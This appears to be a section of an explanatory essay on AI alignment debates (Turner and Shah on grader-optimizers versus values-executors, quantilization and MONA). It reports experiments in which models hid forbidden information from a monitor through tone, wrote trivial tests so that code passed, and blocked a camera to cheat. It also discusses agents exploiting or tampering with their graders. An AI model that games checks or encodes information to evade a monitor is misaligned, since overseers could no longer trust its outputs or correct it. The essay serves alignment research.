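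Reasoning can mislead a grader too. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma, Shah and colleagues trained a language model to decide on invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

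With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to carry the information in its tone. When rewriting two applications that differed only in nationality, it described a Welsh woman's debt-to-income ratio as very low but warned that an English woman had very little disposable income. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities in the test data, the model's performance fell sharply. The monitor was a fairly weak model checking for one thing, so a better one might have caught this. Even so, a grader that can read everything an actor writes may not understand it.

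### Accepting less than the best plan

The remaining repairs leave the grader's errors in place and try to make the actor less likely to find them. The simplest is to set a threshold and carry out any plan that passes it. Turner objects that plans drawn at random from those above a high threshold might still tend to involve building a malign superintelligence. If scores are capped at 1, some good plans may well reach the maximum, but he expects many bad ones to reach it too.

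Jessica Taylor's proposal of 2015, quantilization, replaces the threshold with a fraction. The designers choose a distribution of plans that they trust, such as the plans a person might come up with, and a fraction q. The system then draws at random from the top-scoring fraction q of that distribution. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, which limits the expected harm. For any cost c that is never negative,

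E[c(chosen plan)] ≤ (1/q) · E[c(plan from the trusted distribution)].

The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or where the grader's errors are. The table applies both rules to the earlier worked example, in which one plan in a million was worthless but scored 100.

| Rule for choosing | Chance of a worthless plan | Average real value otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan that scores 5 or more | 0.5% | 2.7 |
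| Any plan that scores 7 or more | 73% | 3.6 |
| Random plan from the top 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4 |
| Random plan from the top 0.001% | 10% | 3.2 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 is disastrous because so few ordinary plans score that high. A designer who didn't know about the flaw would get no warning. With quantilization, the designer knows in advance that choosing from the top 0.1% makes any type of plan at most 1,000 times as likely. More computing power doesn't weaken that limit, whereas in the earlier example a wider search made the worthless plan almost certain. But the risk adds up over repeated choices. A system that chose from the top 0.1% a thousand times would have about a 63% chance of carrying out at least one worthless plan.

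Turner asks where the trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would set the fraction. If every possible sequence of actions is equally likely, he doubts that any fraction would give mostly plans that make diamonds. The objection is serious because the bound depends on how good the distribution is. A distribution of plans that people would plausibly write is safer, but it limits how much the system can improve on people.

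### Sampling instead of ranking

A generative model could supply that distribution. One commenter suggested that human planning resembles a guided image generator, which has learned what realistic pictures look like and uses a second network to steer toward pictures of dogs, for example. Searching directly for the image the second network scores highest would tend to produce meaningless noise. A planner could likewise generate plans from a learned model of plausible ones and use a grader only to steer. Charles Foster, another commenter, agreed that sampling and argmax are different procedures with different results.

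A third commenter argued that the two are nearly the same. Let p be the learned distribution of plans and U the score. Now look for a distribution π that makes the average score high but pays a penalty for moving away from p, by maximizing E[U] under π minus the KL divergence of π from p. The solution is

π(x) ∝ p(x) · e^U(x),

which is the learned distribution reweighted toward high scores. Sampling from a reweighted distribution is therefore the answer to a maximization problem after all.

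The reply gave the practical example of asking GPT-3 for a 600-token essay praising a company. Ordinary sampling gives a reasonable essay, but searching for the essay that scores highest on praise and probability together may return the word "good" 600 times. The commenters nearly agreed that both sides had a point. Sampling solves a maximization over whole distributions, which is different from finding the single best plan.

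This doesn't make sampling safe. In the worked example, the reweighting multiplies the probability of a worthless plan that scores 100 by e¹⁰⁰, so the system chooses such a plan almost every time. Cutting the weight on the score to a tenth reduces that chance to about 2%, but then the other plans are worth only 0.1 on average. Wei Dai made a similar point to a commenter who wanted to replace argmax with softmax. Softmax also gives each option a weight that grows exponentially with its score, so it nearly always chooses an option that scores vastly higher than the others. Protection has to come from a learned distribution in which plans that fool the grader are extremely rare, or from a cap like the one in quantilization.

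### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, limits what an agent can gain from a long plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards from later steps also reinforce earlier ones, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now that earns reward later. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. MONA offers a way to train agents similar to the approval-directed agents that Turner criticized.

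In the loan experiment, the model trained with MONA stopped using nationality. In a programming experiment, a model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests and then poor code. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Using the published data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while the agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

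That result depended on perfect approval. Heath replaced it with a learned overseer, and in the best run the agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. The run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it gives little evidence about how well a learned overseer would keep a more competent agent from cheating.

MONA doesn't change Turner's two estimates, because it doesn't make the grader secure. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to control future rewards, but they note that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval of the current step. They advise designers to keep steps small enough to judge accurately, which matches Turner's view that adversarial inputs are a manageable problem when the set of actions is small. The overseer also has to judge steps by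 predicting their results. When the researchers instead based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the agent cheated again.

### The cost of searching less

All these limits can exclude good plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder. A system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it, since no human overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose risks they consider limited. Other forms of scalable oversight have also seen little use so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

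Wei Dai expects an AI that gives up argmax to lose in a fair contest, such as economic competition, against an AI with the same resources that comes as close to argmax as it can. It would therefore be better if alignment didn't require giving up argmax.

Turner thought this was exactly backwards, because an agent that searches every plan has to consider the ideas best suited to deceive or terrify it, and then spend more effort making sure it rates none of them highly. He thought a wiser agent would ignore most plans and think carefully about where to look next. Wei Dai asked whether that agent wouldn't still be doing argmax over the remaining plans. Turner said that he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that the habits that produce them matter more than the choice among them.

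Turner is right about exhaustive search, which no real system could carry out anyway. But a developer can gain an advantage by searching just somewhat harder than a cautious rival. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more selection improved the answers at first and made them worse only after a certain point. A developer who stops well before that point gives up quality, and one who doesn't know where it is may go past it.

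Another commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, made the objection without mentioning competition. He argued that because planning works, people will probably build systems that generate plans and choose those that score well, or train systems that learn to do this internally. Telling them not to is enough only if planning is unnecessary or everyone can be persuaded to avoid it. Otherwise somebody has to find a safe way to get its benefits, and the only approach he considered remotely close to working was to plan in much the same way toward a safer objective. Turner replied that he had nothing against planning and no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks. He wanted the agent to plan because it valued diamonds itself, and he thought designers would then not have to build a grader that no plan can fool.

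## Whether an agent with its own values escapes the problem

Turner's alternative is a values-executor, an agent that makes diamonds because it values them. Some readers doubted that such an agent could exist, or couldn't picture how it would plan without searching for the plan it rated highest. Turner answered with a story about a character called value-child and later with a sketch of code.

### How value-child plans

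In the story, value-child arrives at school the day after his mother gave him the values of working hard and behaving well. His friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He still has an old shard for games, and he predicts that the conversation will make him daydream in class and learn less.

His planning machinery produces an example of what his new values favour, paying close attention in Mr. Buck's maths class. His prediction from before the change is that he will pay only token attention. This no longer fits what he wants, so he predicts again and now expects to try hard but be distracted by thoughts of the game. The conversation is causing the distraction and he can leave it, so getting away becomes his goal. He asks a friend about a maths problem and starts walking. He notices only some discomfort and a wish for an excuse.

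Like the Bill whose diamonds went missing, value-child compares possible futures without aiming for a high rating.

The code describes an agent that values diamonds:

1. It starts with a plan to do nothing, predicts the consequences, and scores them with its diamond shard.
2. It draws five possible changes to the plan from a generative model, which has learned what plausible changes look like.
3. It predicts the consequences of each change and keeps the first one that improves the score.
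4. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement, then carries out the plan.

Turner says the code leaves a lot out. It also mistakenly predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the changed one, so it would never accept a change. The comments in the code make his intention clear.

### Three claims about values

In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner makes three claims about such agents.

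Turner first argues that values don't have to be flawless. He supposes that a love of candy consists of a few thousand small rules, such as grabbing candy on sight or salivating at the word when hungry. Without the salivation rule, the person would still love candy, but if the rules referred to flowers instead, the person would eat flowers. Values can even be bad in some situations without ruining the outcome. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home, and stays away because he knows this. But Charles Foster pointed out that a value an AI learns in one situation may not become active in another where its designers need it.

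Turner also claims that values guide the search for plans and are not its target. A shard need not score outcomes, so he thinks "maximize my love of candy" has no literal meaning. Someone could search for whatever most excites their candy shard, but they would probably find an adversarial input, even if they truly love candy. His own code fits this claim poorly, because its diamond shard returns a number and the loop keeps changes that raise it.

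Finally, he claims that a reflective agent, one that can think about its own thinking, will avoid plans that would fool it. A diamond-lover could improve its methods of making diamonds, or it could explore plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, which might persuade it of anything. The agent predicts that the simulations would lead to fewer diamonds, so it works on its methods. Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, suggested that an agent could apply its evaluator to the plan "search widely and do whatever scores highest". Since such a search would find the evaluator's mistakes, a sensible evaluator would give that plan a low score.

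The claim about reflection matters most because it explains why a smarter agent need not fall for more of its own mistakes. But the agent has to recognize a dangerous line of thought before following it. A commenter called tailcalled described how this could go wrong. Value-child reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and dies after asking a friend to operate.

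Turner conceded that agents like value-child can make serious mistakes, and that someone who controlled what value-child saw could fool him. But he argued that value-child doesn't go looking for such mistakes. He also thought one shard could mislead another. For example, a shard for luxury goods might propose buying a golden laptop and stress how the purchase helps the economy, to win over a shard for altruism. Turner expects this to stop once an agent is smart enough for its shards to reach a settlement. Until then, part of the agent is searching for arguments that exploit another part, so his second claim has exceptions.

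### Working at cross-purposes

Turner's appeal to the non-adversarial principle, which says that a system's parts should not work against each other, depends on this difference between making mistakes and seeking them. A grader-optimizer's actor tries to fool its grader, whereas a values-executor has no part that tries to fool the rest.

Shah answered that a grader-optimizer isn't necessarily working against itself. If its only goal is a high score, fooling the grader achieves that goal. The conflict appears only if the system includes the designers, and then a values-executor with slightly wrong values has the same conflict. Its designers try to make its values match theirs, while it looks for outcomes that satisfy its own values but may be bad by theirs.

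Shah gave the example of an AI that values diamonds and finds a way to make them with less energy, at the cost of some impurities. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond. Its search for efficiency therefore leads it to cases that its concept of diamond doesn't clearly cover, and it must spend effort making the concept more precise. Turner replied that this agent wants to avoid errors, whereas a grader-optimizer seeks them out. Shah wasn't convinced. He argued that the Bill who wants only to believe that he has diamonds is also avoiding errors, by his own standard. That Bill might study neuroscience and consciousness before putting electrodes in his brain, to make sure that he would still be the one enjoying the belief.

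Shah is right that both designs can set an AI against its designers, but they differ in how easily this happens. Turner asked whether a child who likes mocha is searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. Small differences in values often do no harm, while an agent that wants high scores gains from every exploitable error in its grader.

### Almost-value-child

Shah's main objection was that training might not produce value-child. It might instead produce "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah agreed that good values would remove the danger, but thought Turner had compared the risks of an imperfect grader with the benefits of successfully instilled values.

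Shah worried that training could teach an agent the wrong values, not that it would delete one small rule from a value. Suppose the designers see a picture of diamonds, mistake it for real diamonds, and reward the agent. They may have taught it to value pictures of diamonds. Or suppose the agent makes diamonds while thinking of them as pretty, transparent rocks. The reward could strengthen that thought, and a much more capable version might fill the universe with clear quartz. These values would be dangerous because they would steer the search, as Turner says values do.

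Turner replied that grader-optimization has this difficulty and a second one. Designers would have to train the actor to care about the grader's output, and they would also need a grader that no plan could exploit. Another participant wrote that if instilling the intended motive has difficulty d₁ and securing the grader has difficulty d₂, then building a values-executor has difficulty d₁, while building a grader-optimizer has difficulty d₁ + d₂.

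Shah thought d₂ would be close to zero for anyone who had already dealt with d₁. He argued that to instill the right values, designers must accurately evaluate what the agent does in training, or they will reward the wrong thoughts. If they can evaluate its plans accurately, they also have a good grader. Shah called this argument loose, and said that an 80% solution might be enough to instill values while a grader-optimizer might need more than 99%.

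That gap could determine whether an agent with its own values escapes the problem. Designers can choose easy cases for training, while a grader-optimizer's grader has to correctly judge whatever plans the actor later proposes. Turner imagined people watching an agent between 50 and 1,000 times and noting whether it approached a diamond, which is far easier than judging a superintelligence's plans.

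But a few wrong labels could do a lot of damage. One critic expected a shard's influence to grow exponentially with the number of labels it predicts correctly. If each correct prediction doubled its influence, ten wrong labels would multiply the influence of a shard that exploited them by about a thousand. Turner said that perfect labels were not crucial to his account.

He also expected a values-executor to stay safe after training, because it would protect its own values. Shah doubted this would happen automatically, since if people could edit their own brains, several would probably destroy themselves through carelessness. A values-executor would need caution and judgment about changing itself, and Shah saw no reason these would be easier to teach a values-executor than a grader.

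### Where the two sides ended up

Shah and a commenter, apparently Foster, settled much of this in a long exchange. Both accepted that solving one deeper problem could make either design safe. The commenter described that problem as understanding the reasons behind a model's decisions. Shah described it as evaluating plans accurately, and was happy to count understanding the model's reasons as evaluation. Shah then wrote that they had "basically converged".

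They still preferred different designs. The commenter argued that a grader-optimizer would still want high scores, so people would have to restrain it for as long as it ran. The commenter asked why people who understood its thinking so well wouldn't give it the right values directly. Shah answered that people don't know exactly what they want an AI to value, and might prefer one that follows a process they like, such as doing scientific research or helping them work out what they want. Shah expected some third design to suit this best, but would choose a grader-optimizer if forced to pick between the two.

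Turner also tried to identify his remaining disagreement with Shah. He thought that if designers built the kind of agent they intended, getting good results would be extremely hard with a grader-optimizer and hard with a values-executor. He guessed that Shah would agree about the values-executor but rate the grader-optimizer as very hard instead of extremely hard.

### What counts as a grader-optimizer

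To Shah, Turner's code looked like a grader-optimizer, because it proposes changes, scores them with a diamond shard and keeps those that raise the score. Turner answered that a grader-optimizer would have a shard aimed at the diamond shard's output, rather than a diamond shard itself.

Suppose one plan builds a factory that makes 1,000 diamonds. Another, adapted from an example of Shah's, makes none but causes an arithmetic error that makes the agent's evaluator output infinity. An agent that picks the plan it expects to produce the most diamonds will choose the factory, while one that picks the plan it expects its evaluator to score highest will choose the error, even if both use the same search procedure.

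Shah accepted that the two agents differ, but attributed the difference to a bad grader, because a good one would reject any plan to tamper with it. Turner added that the agents would also think of different plans. An animal campaigner and a business owner, for example, have different ideas, as well as different opinions of the same ideas. Likewise, an agent rewarded in training for high evaluator output would have learned tricks for raising that output. Shah replied that the argument now depended on what training had rewarded, and that this was the original question.

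The factory example is also the easy case, since it involves tampering, which Turner's argument doesn't require. Evaluation-child only applies a model of his mother to each plan, much as the code applies its diamond shard. The two then differ in whether the agent searches for plans that exploit the model, which is hard to tell from the code.

Turner admitted that he had "remained somewhat confused" about exactly what counts as grader-optimization. He tried several definitions and thought none was good enough. Shah wanted a definition that would include approval-directed agents and systems trained by debate, exclude Turner's code, and explain why those agents and systems were likely to end in disaster when the code was not. Without such a definition, Turner's case against particular proposals is weaker than his case against evaluation-child.

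Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, drew the clearest distinction between an agent that chooses plans by how good they seem and one whose goal is the good feeling itself, like a hedonist. He thought people do the first almost by definition, since they do what they feel motivated to do. Each agent's goal is something in its picture of the world. The first agent's goal might be diamonds, while the hedonist's is a high score from its own evaluator. Byrnes thought that choosing plans by score could lead an agent to pursue the score itself, but didn't have to. Turner found nothing to disagree with.

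Byrnes's distinction explains why value-child can compare plans without being a grader-optimizer. It doesn't resolve Shah's worry about wrong values, and Byrnes made a point similar to Shah's. An agent may care directly about diamonds but have a different concept of them from its programmer's. A plan the programmer considers an exploit then looks to the agent like a clever way to make diamonds.

Turner later reread his second post and was still excited about it. He called it a "medium-sized insight" into how agents think, and said it sometimes applies to people and might eventually apply to agents built on language models.

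### Values turned into an explicit goal

Even if training produced value-child, he might not stay that way. In an episode of AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, Quintin Pope was asked whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimize one coherent goal or have a mixture of desires that depend on the situation. Thane Ruthenis had argued that it would pursue a single goal in the comments on *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*.

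Ruthenis imagines value-child moving to a tropical island to live with his grandmother, who bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. His lessons are now recorded videos that he can put off forever. His old habits for avoiding distraction don't fit this place, and learning new ones would take time. But he can study his own behaviour, conclude that he values working hard, and make that his explicit goal. He can maximize this goal, unlike a shard, so he can identify new distractions and plan around them.

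Ruthenis expects a mature AI to do this with all its values and combine them into one utility function. A kind person who doesn't want to kill, likes to cheer people up and tries to be a good friend might become a utilitarian and then a well-meaning extremist. An AI that once cared about people might similarly decide that this care served some higher purpose that doesn't require people.

A commenter replied that value-child's existing shards would have to choose the new goal, so they would control him as much as before. The commenter also doubted that many people who grow up with ordinary kindness abandon it for an ideology. Even philosophically minded people mostly keep making decisions as they did before, because their current values steer them away from giving those values up.

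Turner expects many shard-based agents to end up with something like a utility function. For example, an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds would want to stop daydreaming about dogs when it should be working. But he expects its shards to steer it away from any utility function that it can foresee leading to an absurd outcome, such as a universe half full of tiny dog-like shapes. A commenter, apparently Wei Dai, replied that the shards might make a mistake, that a function acceptable to them might be bad for people, and that competition might force the AI to change before it was ready.

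The island example shows why a capable agent would want explicit goals. It doesn't show that one goal would replace all its other values. An agent that understood the danger of oversimplifying its values would have reason to go slowly. But that caution would protect the agent's own values, so it is little comfort to people if training gave the agent the wrong ones.

### Which kind of agent training produces

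Turner argued in his earlier post "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that training an agent with reward need not make it want reward. What the agent comes to want depends on which computations the reward strengthens.

Training does not necessarily find the agent that would earn the most reward. Pope offered evidence against a similar assumption, that training finds the lowest error a network can reach. He cited the paper on Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, which compared two models with 1.4 billion parameters, one trained directly and one that learned from a larger model. The second had a lower error, which would be impossible if direct training had already reached the minimum. Turner concluded that the details of training matter, and that one cannot simply treat a trained agent as trying to score as high as possible.

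Ruthenis took up the question in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022), which grants that shard theory describes a real stage in how agents form values. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose whole intelligence serves one fixed goal. Ruthenis observes that each training update tends to make later updates smaller. An agent that already pursued what training rewards would need little further change, so training might drift toward such agents. A reply pointed out that an agent could also need little change because it stopped exploring, avoided rewards, broke out of training, or pursued something that merely correlates with reward.

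Shah expected most AI systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals, even if developers trained them with debate or similar methods. Despite their wider dispute, Turner agreed, and wrote that people "thankfully" won't get grader-optimizers. If they are right, Turner's argument gives little reason to avoid those methods in training, but it also doesn't show that the resulting goals will be the right ones.

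An agent's behaviour in training may not reveal its goal. The commenter who debated Shah used the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs toward a coin. The agent may have learned to seek the coin, or to reach the right-hand corner where the coin has always been. Designers can find out by moving the coin. Similarly, the agent that learned to block the camera in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment may have been pursuing reward, or it may have learned to value pushing in two boxes for its own sake. To find out, someone would have to test it in a situation where those goals lead to different actions.
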